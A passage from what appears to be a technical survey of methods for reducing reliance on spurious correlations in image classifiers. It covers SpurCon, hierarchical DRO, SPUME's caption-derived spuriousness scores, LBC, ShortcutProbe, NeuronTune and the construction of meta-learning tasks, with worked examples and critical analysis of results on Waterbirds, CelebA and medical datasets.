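SSA and PG-DRO have to train this predictor. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, August 2026) showed that a large pretrained image encoder makes this training unnecessary. An expert picks ten images from each group, or 40 in all for two classes and a binary attribute. The encoder turns them into feature vectors, and the average vector of the 20 images that share an attribute value is the prototype for that value. Every other image gets the attribute value whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to its feature vector, as in a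 centroid classifier. The estimates have an AUC of 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on CheXpert (chest X-rays, where the attribute is a visible medical device) and 80.9% on ISIC 2020 (skin lesions, where it is a ruler in the picture). AUC is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it. Using more than ten images per group brought little further gain on Waterbirds.

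Collecting forty labels is more work than it sounds because the expert has to find the images first. Only 5% of the waterbird images in the Waterbirds training set show land, so an expert browsing them at random would need to look at about 195 to find ten. Written records, where they exist, can shorten the search.

SpurCon then freezes the encoder and trains a small network on top of it with a contrastive loss, which pulls the feature vectors of some pairs of images together and pushes others apart. For image $i$ the loss is

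$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|} \sum_{p \in P_k(i)} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(\cos(z_i, z_a)/\tau)},$$

where $z$ is a feature vector, $\tau$ is a scaling constant and the sets $P_k(i)$ contain images of the same class as $i$. $P_1$ holds images that share an identifier with $i$, such as the patient, and differ in the spurious attribute. $P_2$ holds images that share both the identifier and the attribute, and $P_3$ the rest of the class. The weights $\alpha$ are 4, 2 and 1, so the strongest pull is between, say, two X-rays of one patient with and without a chest tube. On an artificial dataset, with true attribute labels, worst-group accuracy was 60.3% with equal weights and 80.7% with decreasing ones. A logistic regression on the new features makes the final prediction.

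| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on encoder features | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| The same with inverse-frequency weights | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
| JTT | 84.5 | 57.3 | 51.0 |
| DFR, estimated labels | 82.2 | 58.6 | 26.9 |
| SpurCon | 87.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |

The comparison with JTT and DFR varies both the encoder and the training method. Nadir and colleagues ran those two methods on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, while SpurCon uses CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, or its medical counterpart BiomedCLIP. The weighted logistic regression is a fairer comparison because it uses the same features and estimated labels as SpurCon. It accounts for most of the improvement on all three datasets, and the contrastive loss adds 7.7, 2.0 and 6.4 points. On Waterbirds, SpurCon also uses the bird's species as the identifier,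 while the other methods get only the class label. The smallest ISIC test group has 27 images, which gives a standard error of 9.2 points at 65% accuracy, so I would not read much into the lead there.

Enough label errors cancel the benefit. On ISIC, flipping 10% of the expert's labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 64.0%, and flipping 20% lowered it to 58.9%. Errors in the estimated labels did more harm because they are no longer averaged out. With 20% of the estimated labels flipped, SpurCon scored 54.7%, below the 58.6% of the weighted logistic regression.

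### Shifts inside a group

All these methods treat the training images of a group as a fair sample of that group, which is a strong assumption for waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 training images. Jo and colleagues tested this assumption by making the minority group differ between training and test. In their shifted Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards, in the training set and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test set. In their shifted CelebA, none of the blond men wear glasses in the training set and all of them do in the test set.

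Their remedy, *hierarchical DRO*, enlarges the ambiguity set. Group proportions may change freely, as in group DRO, and the distribution within each group may also move by up to a radius $\epsilon_g$. They measure the movement between feature vectors instead of pixels, so a small step can correspond to a meaningful change in the image. The resulting training objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\!\left[\max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell(z', y)\right],$$

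where $z(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$ and $\ell(z', y)$ is the loss of the final layer on a perturbed vector $z'$. Strictly, this is an upper bound on the worst loss over the ambiguity set, since some perturbed vectors may not correspond to any real image.

The algorithm adds one step to group DRO. Before updating the weights, it moves each feature vector a short way in the direction that raises its loss, and if the vector leaves the allowed ball, pulls it back to the edge. It then updates the group weights and the network using the shifted vectors. To first order, the inner maximum equals the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon_g$ times the size of the loss gradient at $z(x)$, so the method penalises a classifier whose loss rises steeply around its training images.

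The radius is $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, which is larger for smaller groups because a small sample is a less reliable guide to its group. On Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. To choose $\epsilon$ without seeing the shifted test data, Jo and colleagues arrange each group's images along a line by similarity, hold out the fifth at one end and then the fifth at the other, and keep the value that works best on the held-out minority images.

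| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | Shifted Waterbirds | CelebA | Shifted CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| DFR, training data only | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| Hierarchical DRO | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

Without a shift, hierarchical DRO and group DRO score almost the same. The shift in CelebA lowers group DRO's score by almost 30 points, although it had the correct group label for every training image. Hierarchical DRO scores 12 points higher than group DRO under the shift, but still 18 points below its own unshifted score. The spread over three training runs is 3.2 points for group DRO and 2.0 for hierarchical DRO. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the sampling error probably exceeds that spread, but a 12-point difference is hard to attribute to noise alone.

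In the Waterbirds columns, both methods score higher with the shift than without it. Jo and colleagues trace this to the three mislabelled species, which they corrected only in the shifted version. With the labels corrected in the original dataset as well, group DRO scores 94.1% and hierarchical DRO 95.1%, both above their shifted scores. The change from waterfowl to seabirds therefore lowers group DRO's score by 2.4 points, far less than the glasses do. Presumably, the network represents gulls and mallards more similarly than it does faces with and without glasses.

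Both levels of the ambiguity set seem to matter. When Jo and colleagues let the whole training distribution move within a single radius, without treating groups separately, worst-group accuracy on the shifted datasets was much lower at every radius they tried. Shen and colleagues object that one gradient step solves the inner maximisation only roughly, and that the rule $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ is a heuristic that still needs a search over $\epsilon$. They replace the inner maximum with a substitute that can be computed exactly, and learn a separate radius for each group by bilevel optimisation on validation data.

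## Finding candidate attributes and scoring how spurious they are

Group DRO, JTT and similar methods each use a single division of the training images into groups. SPUME starts from a list of a hundred or more candidate attributes taken from automatically generated captions. For every class, it computes how much the classifier's accuracy varies with each attribute. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) uses the same kind of list and the same score in a second method, Learning beyond Classes (LBC).

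### From captions to a list of attributes

A vision-language model (VLM) relates images and text. In SPUME, Zheng and colleagues use two that write captions, BLIP and ViT-GPT2, and apply them without any further training on the dataset at hand. The procedure has three steps:

1. The VLM writes a short caption for each image.
2. A language-processing program keeps the nouns and adjectives of each caption. From "a bird perched on top of a tree branch" it would keep "bird", "top" and "tree branch".
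3. Words that occur fewer than ten times drop out. The remaining words are the candidate attributes, and an image has an attribute if its caption contains the word.

The table gives the results with ViT-GPT2. NICO contains images of ten kinds of animals in contexts such as "on grass" or "in cage", and ImageNet-9 contains ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad animal classes.

| Dataset | Attributes found | Average per image | Processing time on one GPU |
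|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 144 | 4.3 | 9.7 minutes |
| CelebA | 345 | 4.3 | 4.6 hours |
| NICO | 199 | 4.0 | 16.2 minutes |
| ImageNet-9 | 442 | 4.3 | 1.5 hours |

BLIP finds more attributes overall, and about twice as many on CelebA. Captioning runs once per dataset, and the finished classifier needs no captions. At this stage, the attribute list mixes words for backgrounds with words for the animals.

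### The spuriousness score

Take one class and one attribute. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on the training images of the class that have the attribute, and $b$ its accuracy on those that lack it. The *spuriousness score* is

$$\gamma = \tanh\left|\ln\frac{a}{b}\right|.$$

If every image of the class has the attribute, or none does, one of the two accuracies is undefined, and Zheng and colleagues set the score to zero. The first case is meant to cover words for the class object itself. In the second case, the data contain no association to exploit.

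The formula has a simpler form. By definition, $\tanh x = (e^{2x}-1)/(e^{2x}+1)$. If $a \ge b$, then $x = \ln(a/b)$ and $e^{2x} = a^2/b^2$. Multiplying numerator and denominator by $b^2$ gives $(a^2-b^2)/(a^2+b^2)$, and the case $a < b$ only swaps the letters, so

$$\gamma = \frac{|a^2-b^2|}{a^2+b^2}.$$

Accuracies of 0.98 and 0.60 give $0.6004/1.3204 = 0.45$, while 0.95 and 0.90 give $0.0925/1.7125 = 0.05$. When the two accuracies are close, the score is roughly their relative difference. Only their ratio matters, so 0.40 and 0.02, which are also 38 points apart, score above 0.99. (In LBC, this version led to higher worst-group accuracy than alternatives such as the plain difference.)

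The score uses an absolute value, so an attribute that lowers accuracy ranks as high as one that raises it, as Zheng and colleagues intend. For example, a classifier that relies on water tends to mistake a landbird beside a pool for a waterbird, and the score flags "pool" for landbirds even though few landbirds appear with one.

For an ERM network on Waterbirds, the ten highest-scoring attributes for landbirds are "pool", "boat", "building", "pond", "surfboard", "sandy", "beach", "water", "body" and "frisbee". For waterbirds they are "stream", "forest", "building", "pile", "front", "middle", "animal", "photo", "tree" and "branch". Each list mainly names the background that is unusual for the class, even though the procedure was given no information that background was the problem.

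Incomplete captions are a likely explanation. ViT-GPT2 captions are at most 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so they often leave out something visible. Suppose that a classifier is right on 99% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water and 60% of the 56 on land, and that one captioner always mentions the background while another mentions it half the time.

| Attribute, for waterbirds | Accuracy with the word | Accuracy without it | Score |
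|---|---|---|---|
| "Land", always mentioned | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| "Land", mentioned half the time | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| "Water", always mentioned | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| "Water", mentioned half the time | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

If the captioner leaves out "water" half the time, the set without that word contains about 530 ordinary waterbirds on water as well as the 56 on land, so the low accuracy on the 56 has little effect on the set's average. The same reliance on background then scores 0.04 when measured with "water", compared with 0.45 for the other word. The score therefore works best for attributes that are rare within a class, and it reveals a common cue mainly when the captions also name the alternative.

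### What the score measures

The score compares accuracies on two sets of images that may differ in much more than the attribute. For instance, close-up photographs may be easier to classify because the animal fills the frame. The word "close" is among the ten highest-scoring words for crabs in ImageNet-9. To test whether the classifier uses an attribute, one would need to change the attribute and leave the rest of the image alone. A high score is better read as a sign that the classifier's accuracy differs between parts of the class that the word roughly separates.

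Even when the classifier relies on an attribute, the score can't show whether the attribute is spurious. A core feature that only some captions mention can score high. Suppose 80% of the captions of cat photographs contain the word "cat", and the classifier is right on 99% of the photographs with those captions and 70% of the other cat photographs. Then "cat" scores 0.33 for the class cat. This seems to happen in practice, since the top ten for cats in ImageNet-9 includes "cat", the top ten for birds includes "bird" and "hummingbird", and the top ten for bears in NICO includes "bear". Setting the score to zero for a word that appears in every caption of the class doesn't prevent this, because the rule doesn't apply if even one caption lacks the word.

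How much harm this does probably depends on the word. Cats whose captions omit "cat" are likely to be small, hidden or oddly posed, and extra training on them should do no damage. "Blonde" is more worrying. It is among the top ten for the *non-blond* class in CelebA, presumably because the classifier often errs on people with light hair whom the dataset labels non-blond. Treating the word as spurious would train the classifier to rely less on the feature that defines the class. *MAVias* (2025) addresses this problem by tagging each image with a wide range of visual features and having a large language model pick out those that define the class, which leaves the others as potential biases. The method decides which features are core using general knowledge instead of accuracy figures, which should work well for cats and perhaps less well for specialised classes.

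Memorisation causes a different problem. The accuracies come from the training images, so every score shrinks as the classifier fits those images better. At accuracies of 1.00 and 0.98, the score is 0.02. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. It would have $a = b = 1$ and a score of exactly zero for all 144 attributes, although its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%. LBC's first network probably avoids this extreme because it trains on randomly cropped and flipped images, and Zheng and colleagues keep the version with the best validation accuracy. Computing the score on held-out images would be a more direct remedy. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), a later method, looks for shortcuts on held-out images for this reason.

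Small subsets make the scores noisy. If ten images of a class have a certain word, and the classifier's true accuracy is 0.90 with or without it, there is a 7% chance that the classifier gets seven or fewer of the ten right, which gives the word a score of about 0.25 or more. The minimum of ten occurrences does little to prevent this, because it applies to the word list that all classes share. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, so a word that occurs ten times in the dataset describes only two or three waterbirds on average. When a word describes a single image of a class, it scores 1 if the classifier gets that image wrong. This may explain some of the odder entries in the top-ten lists, such as "frisbee" for landbirds. A minimum count per class, or a standard error next to each score, would be an easy improvement.

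Finally, a captioner can only supply attributes that it can put into words. Zheng and colleagues address part of this problem in the LBC paper. They accept that the VLM might describe a lemon on a tree as a yellow bird, but point out that images grouped by a wrong word can still have something in common. In the CelebA samples, photographs with "christmas tree" in their captions have backgrounds in the colours of a decorated tree, and people in photographs with "phone" in their captions hold a hand close to their face. Training needs only the grouping, but the wrong words would mislead someone who reads the list to learn what the classifier relies on. LBC relies on ordinary data augmentation, such as random crops, to handle object size and orientation, which captions rarely mention.

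These replies don't cover specialised images. ShortcutProbe cites classifiers that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from metal tokens that differed between hospitals. A captioner trained on everyday photographs is unlikely to mention such a token, and if it never does, the token can't be scored as an attribute. Cues at the level of a few pixels pose the same problem because they are hard to describe in any caption.

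*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2024) presents Bias-to-Text, which collects the words common to the captions of *misclassified* images and then uses a second vision-language model to measure how well each word matches those images. This check partly guards against words that the captioner misapplied. The method recovered gender in CelebA and the background in Waterbirds, but it too depends on the captioner naming the cue.

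### Learning beyond Classes

LBC uses the scores to describe each image by the attributes that seem to affect its classification. An image's *spuriousness embedding* is a vector with one entry per attribute, or 144 entries for Waterbirds. Each entry is the attribute's score for the image's class if the caption contains the attribute, and zero otherwise. On average, about four entries can be nonzero for a Waterbirds image.

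K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest mean, then sorts the images of all classes together into $K$ clusters. Zheng and colleagues set $K = 3$ on most datasets. An image of class $y$ in cluster $p$ gets the finer label

$$g = p + (y-1)K,$$

so with two classes and three clusters there are six labels, and a waterbird (class 2) in cluster 2 gets label 5. LBC replaces the classifier's last layer with one that has six outputs and trains the whole network to predict the finer label. For a new image, it takes the highest output, divides its number by $K$ and rounds up. Output 5 gives $5/3$, which rounds up to class 2.

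The finer labels resemble the easy and hard nodes of the neural classification tree, but here they come from caption words instead of individual errors. They are meant to make the network find features beyond the background, because it must tell several kinds of waterbird apart and also separate them all from landbirds.

LBC also balances the training batches in two ways. Within a class, each cluster supplies the same number of images. Between classes, the share of class $c$ is

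$$\rho_c = \frac{\log(\sigma_c + 1)}{\sum_{c'} \log(\sigma_{c'} + 1)},$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the class's cluster sizes, so a class with more uneven clusters gets more images. Suppose the landbird clusters have 3,000, 500 and 182 images and the waterbird clusters 900, 150 and 63. The standard deviations are 1,260 and 376, and landbirds get 55% of each batch, compared with 77% of the dataset. In a batch of 128, each landbird cluster supplies about 23 images and each waterbird cluster about 19. The smallest waterbird cluster makes up 1.3% of the dataset and 15% of the batch.

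Reducing one kind of reliance may increase another, so LBC recomputes the scores, clusters and labels in every epoch. An epoch here is only 20 batches, so over 50 epochs the network trains on 128,000 images, less than one pass through CelebA. The LBC rows in the table are averages over five runs.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 66.4 | 45.7 |
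| MaskTune | None | 86.4 ± 1.9 | 78.0 ± 1.2 |
| LBC | None | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 81.2 ± 1.5 |
| LBC | Validation, to choose the model | 88.1 ± 1.4 | 87.4 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 |

Without group labels, LBC chooses its model by pseudo-unbiased accuracy, which averages validation accuracy over the detected attributes. It improves on ERM by 21 points on Waterbirds and 36 on CelebA. Its lead over MaskTune, a method that trains on partly masked images, is within the spread between runs on Waterbirds. On CelebA the lead is 3.2 points, but the standard error from testing on 180 blond men is 2.9 points. Choosing the model with group labels on the validation set adds 6.2 points on CelebA, so even a method that detects its own attributes benefits a good deal from group labels during model selection.

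Zheng and colleagues also rank LBC above the other methods that use validation labels, but they list DFR at only 80.2% on Waterbirds and 69.4% on CelebA, while Garg and colleagues list it at 92.1% and 86.9%. The lower figures probably come from a version of DFR that does not refit the last layer on the labelled validation images. Compared with the higher figures, LBC would be behind DFR on Waterbirds and about level with it on CelebA.

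The gains extend beyond datasets with one planted attribute. On NICO, where the validation and test sets include contexts that the training set lacks, LBC reached 65.3% average test accuracy, compared with 52.8% for the next best method and 42.6% for ERM. Zheng and colleagues also trained it on ImageNet-9 and tested it on matching classes from ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that standard networks tend to misclassify. LBC scored 40.6%, compared with 36.0% for the next best method and 24.9% for ERM.

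When Zheng and colleagues removed the method's components one at a time on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy dropped every time, and it dropped most when they stopped balancing clusters within a class. It also dropped when they replaced the scores in the embedding with ones and zeros marking whether each word was present, so the scores contribute something beyond the captions. Using more than ten clusters also gave worse results.

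Zheng and colleagues also started LBC from a randomly initialised network on ImageNet-9. Validation accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 93.7% when LBC started from an ERM network without ImageNet pretraining and 97.0% with pretraining. They attribute the low accuracy to the noisy scores that an untrained network gives. This is plausible, but the effect of noisy scores is hard to separate from that of the learning rate. They trained LBC at 0.0001, whereas their ERM network without pretraining started at 0.05, and a randomly initialised network may learn too slowly at the lower rate.

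The spuriousness scores also fall after LBC training on Waterbirds. This is weaker evidence than the test accuracies, since scores on the training set also fall when a network merely fits its training images better. The CelebA scores are more informative because they fall for the blond class but rise for the non-blond class. Average accuracy on CelebA also drops from 95.5% to 92.2%, so LBC evidently gains some of its accuracy on blond men by losing accuracy on the much larger non-blond class.

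### Blurring the images of a fully trained network

Captions can help show where a classifier is unreliable, and so can testing the classifier itself. Kumar proposed a simple test in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (August 2026). It works on a network trained to convergence, where the training loss no longer separates rare groups from common ones and the spuriousness score would be close to zero.

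The test blurs every training image and records whether the predicted class changes. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, enough to remove fine detail while keeping coarse shapes and colours. Each class is then split into two pseudo-groups, the images whose prediction changed and those whose prediction did not. A second network trains from the original ImageNet weights, sampling the four pseudo-groups equally. The test needs two predictions per image but doesn't require group labels or choosing an early stopping point.

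| Group in Waterbirds | Training images | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flags 462 images in total, of which 169 (36.6%) are from the two minority groups. Those 169 make up 70.4% of all minority images. Worst-group accuracy rises from 57.3% for ERM to 80.8%. The same sampling with true group labels reaches 85.8%.

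The 293 majority images among those flagged dilute the rebalancing, although Kumar argues that they do little harm because giving a majority image extra weight is less harmful than missing a rare one. Each pseudo-group supplies a quarter of the sampled images, and about two-thirds of the flagged landbirds are majority images. Landbirds on water end up as about 9% of the samples and waterbirds on land as 13%, whereas true labels would give each 25%. Consistent with this, test accuracy on landbirds on water rises only from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% when true labels are used.

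Kumar attributes the signal to memorisation, arguing that the network classifies ordinary images by a shared rule, such as the background, and fits each exception individually, which makes its predictions for the exceptions fragile. A simpler explanation is that blurring removes the details of the bird but leaves the colours of the lake or forest, so any network that uses both cues will tend to switch to the class that the background suggests. Predictions for waterbirds on land would then change more often than those for waterbirds on water, even if the network had never seen the images in training. Applying the test to held-out images would help to separate the two explanations.

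The difference matters for datasets where the spurious attribute is a fine detail, such as the metal token on an X-ray. The blur would remove that attribute and could flag the majority images instead. Kumar tested only Waterbirds, with one training run, did not vary the blur size, and made no matched comparison with other methods that infer groups. The 23.5-point gain over ERM is far too large for sampling error to explain, but it is not known whether the signal exists in other datasets.

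### Shortcuts among the classifier's own features

ShortcutProbe and NeuronTune, two 2025 methods from the same team as SPUME, look for spurious cues in the feature vectors of an ERM network. Both then refit the last layer, as DFR does, but without group labels. Because neither needs a verbal description of the cue, they partly avoid the limits of captions.

ShortcutProbe compares images of different classes that the classifier assigns to the *same* class. Whatever they share cannot define the class, at least in principle, since some of them do not belong to it. The method searches for a small set of directions in feature space, the columns of a matrix $A$, and projects each feature vector $v$ onto them:

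$$P_A v = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v.$$

It adjusts $A$ until the last layer gives the same prediction from the projection as from the whole vector, for both correctly and wrongly classified images. A second term keeps the projection close to $v$.

Suppose the first feature is +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The last layer adds the shape feature to twice the background feature and predicts "waterbird" when the sum is positive. A waterbird on water scores 3 and a landbird on water scores 1, so the layer predicts "waterbird" for both. Projecting either image's feature vector onto the background direction gives (0, 1), which scores 2, so both predictions stay the same. Projecting the landbird's vector onto the shape direction gives a score of −1, which changes the prediction, so shape is not the shortcut.

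The method then refits the last layer to minimise

$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ori}}}{\mathcal L_{\mathrm{spu}}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ori}}$ is the loss on the whole feature vectors and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{spu}}$ the loss on their projections. The new layer should classify well from the full vector and badly from the shortcut alone. Zheng and colleagues call $\lambda$ the regularisation strength, but it multiplies the whole quotient, so it changes the size of the training steps and leaves the minimum where it was. The quotient also rewards more than ignoring the shortcut. A layer that is confidently wrong about the projections has a higher $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{spu}}$ than one that is merely unsure, and only the numerator limits this.

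For both steps, the method uses images from a held-out set with class labels, keeping those on which the classifier is most confident. The number of directions in $A$ needs tuning, because the projection misses shortcuts if there are too few and includes irrelevant information if there are too many.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, work with single neurons, the individual numbers in the feature vector. For neuron $i$ and class $y$ they compute

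$$\delta_i^y = \mathrm{median}(\text{activation on misclassified images of } y) - \mathrm{median}(\text{activation on correctly classified images of } y).$$

If $\delta_i^y$ is positive, the neuron is more active on images of class $y$ that the classifier gets wrong than on those it gets right. Suppose a neuron that responds to forest has a median activation of 2.0 on misclassified waterbirds and 0.3 on correctly classified ones. Its $\delta$ is 1.7, so NeuronTune sets the neuron's activation to zero before refitting the last layer. A neuron that responds to the waterbird's shape, with medians of 0.5 and 1.5, has a $\delta$ of −1.0, so NeuronTune keeps it.

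A linear model shows why this might work. Suppose the class is $y = \pm\mu$, and the spurious part of the input is $\gamma y$ in most (ordinary) images and $-\gamma y$ in a few exceptional ones, plus noise. For the positive class, the spurious part contributes $\mu\gamma^\top w_i$ to a neuron with weights $w_i$ on that part in an ordinary image, and $-\mu\gamma^\top w_i$ in an exceptional one. If the classifier gets the ordinary images right and the exceptional ones wrong, and the core features contribute equally to both medians, then $\delta_i \approx -2\mu\gamma^\top w_i$. This is positive exactly when the neuron responds to the cue that usually accompanies the other class.

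In the same model, Zheng and colleagues prove that suppressing these neurons and refitting brings the classifier closer to the unbiased solution. Unexpectedly, this happens because the weight on the core part moves towards its ideal value, while the weight on the spurious part stays the same. Reliance on the spurious attribute therefore falls only in relative terms. They expect the procedure to lower average accuracy slightly.

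Like the spuriousness score, both methods infer what is spurious from errors, which can have other causes. A classifier may misclassify some waterbirds simply because they look like landbirds. A neuron that responds to landbird shape would then be more active on misclassified waterbirds, and NeuronTune would suppress it. ShortcutProbe could likewise mistake a shared body shape for a shortcut.

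## Building the training tasks and meta-training the classifier

In SPUME, Zheng and colleagues use the spuriousness scores to choose images for each meta-learning task so that the support and query images of a class have different attributes. A classifier that relies on the attributes in the support set then makes mistakes on the query set. The training loop draws thousands of these tasks and adjusts the feature extractor to reduce the mistakes.

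### Drawing the images for a task

For each class $c$, SPUME draws two attributes. The probability of drawing attribute $a$ is its spuriousness score as a share of the class's total:

$$P(a \mid c) = \frac{\gamma_{a,c}}{\sum_{a'} \gamma_{a',c}}.$$

For each class, the support set contains ten images whose captions mention the first attribute but not the second, and the query set contains ten whose captions mention the second but not the first. A Waterbirds task therefore has 40 images, half of them waterbirds.

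Suppose waterbirds had only four candidate attributes:

| Attribute | Score | Probability of being drawn first |
|---|---|---|
| "Forest" | 0.45 | 56% |
| "Branch" | 0.30 | 38% |
| "Water" | 0.04 | 5% |
| "Rock" | 0.01 | 1% |

"Forest" and "branch", in either order, would then make up 82% of the pairs. Most tasks would take the waterbirds in both the support and query sets from land backgrounds, so the words would change between the sets while the background stayed the same.

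Only the ratios between the scores affect the draws, so SPUME would build the same tasks if training cut all four scores to a tenth. Late in training, the choice of attributes may therefore mostly follow noise in the scores. Rare words add to the problem. If the list above also included a word that scored 1 because of a single misclassified waterbird, that word would be drawn first 56% of the time, though it could not fill a set of ten.

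### The loss and its scale

With $h(x)$ the feature vector of image $x$ and $\mathbf w_c$ the centroid of class $c$ in the support set, the loss of the task is the average cross-entropy over the query set $Q$:

$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} \log \frac{\exp(\tau\cos(\mathbf w_y, h(x)))}{\sum_k \exp(\tau\cos(\mathbf w_k, h(x)))}.$$

*Meta-Baseline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this loss before SPUME, with the same centroids and scaled cosines, for few-shot learning, in which a classifier has to recognise new classes from a few images of each. It drew the images for each task at random from that task's classes, so SPUME's innovation is how it chooses the images.

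Take a query image whose cosine is 0.8 with the centroid of its own class and 0.6 with that of the other class. At a scale of $\tau = 5$, the probability of the right class is

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{3}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} = 0.73,$$

and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. At $\tau = 50$, the exponents are 40 and 30, and the loss is 0.00005. The image is equally close to both centroids in the two cases, but with the larger scale training almost ignores it. If the cosines were the other way round, so that the classifier got the image wrong, the loss would be 1.31 at $\tau = 5$ and 10.0 at $\tau = 50$. A large scale therefore concentrates training on the mistakes, while a small one keeps pulling correctly classified images towards their own centroid.

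The scale can also be too small. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so with two classes and $\tau = 1$ the loss cannot fall below $\ln(1+e^{-2}) = 0.13$, even for an image that lies exactly on its own centroid and opposite the other. With more classes the minimum loss is higher, because the centroids cannot all point in opposite directions. In *TADAM* (2018), a study of few-shot learning, scaling the cosine raised accuracy from 54.5% to 68.2% on tasks with five classes and five support images per class. Chen and colleagues let training adjust the scale, starting from $\tau = 10$.

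### The training algorithm and its cost

SPUME's training algorithm takes a pretrained feature extractor and runs as follows:

1. Caption the images once and extract the attributes.
2. At the start of an epoch, classify the training images with the current network and recompute the score of every attribute for every class.
3. Draw the attributes and images for a task, compute the class centroids from the support set, and measure the loss $\mathcal L$ on the query set.
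4. Adjust the weights of the feature extractor to reduce $\mathcal L$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all the tasks of the epoch. Then measure pseudo-unbiased accuracy on the validation set, and keep the network if it is the best so far.
6. After the last epoch, return the best network. Class centroids of training images serve as its classifier.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, training runs for 100 epochs of 80 tasks each. In the code that Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) published as *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning (SPUME)*, one script extracts the attributes and a second trains the network. The last line of the second script's output gives the results for the model selected by pseudo-unbiased accuracy.

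The length of an epoch here depends little on the size of the dataset. A full run of 8,000 tasks uses 320,000 images, counting repeats. That equals 67 passes through the Waterbirds training set but only two through CelebA's. The long ERM runs of Sagawa and colleagues used 1.4 million images on Waterbirds and 8.1 million on CelebA.

On a large dataset, scoring takes more computation than training on the tasks. If step 2 covers the whole training set in every epoch, it needs about 480,000 predictions on Waterbirds and 16 million on CelebA. A prediction takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step on the same image, because it needs no gradients. A SPUME run therefore takes about a third as much computation as the long ERM run on Waterbirds and about 70% as much on CelebA, where scoring makes up 94% of SPUME's total. This fits Zheng and colleagues' estimate that SPUME needs close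 to the same computation as ordinary training, although captioning adds to this. Scoring only a random sample of the CelebA images, or rescoring only every few epochs, would avoid most of the computation.

### When a task penalises reliance on the background

Zheng and colleagues argue that these tasks make the classifier invariant to spurious correlations. The centroids reflect the attributes of the support images, but the query images have different attributes, so only features that hold across both sets can keep the loss low. Their example task shows that this argument needs a further condition. Its landbirds have "horse" in the support set and "ocean" in the query set, and its waterbirds have "grass field" in the support set and "group" in the query set.

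Pictures of landbirds rarely contain horses, so the captioner probably made a mistake on the support landbirds, whose background is presumably land. The support waterbirds are on grass, which is also land. The query landbirds are over the ocean. "Group" does not describe a background, but 95% of the training waterbirds are on water, so the query waterbirds probably are too. Both classes therefore move from land to water between the support and query sets. Because the background does not distinguish the classes in the support set, a classifier built on that set has no reason to associate water with waterbirds.

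The two-number model from the introduction to meta-learning (±1 for the bird's shape, $\pm b$ for the background) quantifies the effect. In the example task, the landbird centroid is $(-1,-b)$ and the waterbird centroid is $(1,-b)$. A query landbird over the ocean has the vector $(-1, b)$. Its cosine is $(1-b^2)/(1+b^2)$ with its own centroid and −1 with the other, so the classifier classifies the query correctly however large $b$ is.

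The loss still depends on $b$. At $b = 3$, the two cosines are −0.8 and −1, a difference of 0.2, and the loss is 0.31 at $\tau = 5$, the same as in the worked example above. A strong background feature makes all vectors on land point in nearly the same direction, which brings the two centroids close together, and a smaller $b$ would separate them. This penalty would be the same if the query birds were also on land, so it does not come from the change of background, on which the argument for invariance rests.

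The penalty is much larger when the background is correlated with the class in the support set and the query image goes against that correlation. The table shows the three cases at $\tau = 5$. The margin is the cosine with the right centroid minus the cosine with the wrong one.

| Support backgrounds | Background of the query image | Margin | Loss, $b=3$ | Loss, $b=1$ | Loss, $b=1/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
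| Different for the two classes | As in its own class's support images | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Same for both classes | Either | $2/(1+b^2)$ | 0.31 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| Different for the two classes | As in the other class's support images | $2(1-b^2)/(1+b^2)$ | 8.0 | 0.69 | 0.0003 |

In the first row, training creates no pressure to change $b$. In the second, the pressure is weak, and a scale of 50 would remove it almost entirely. Reliance on the background causes errors only in the third row.

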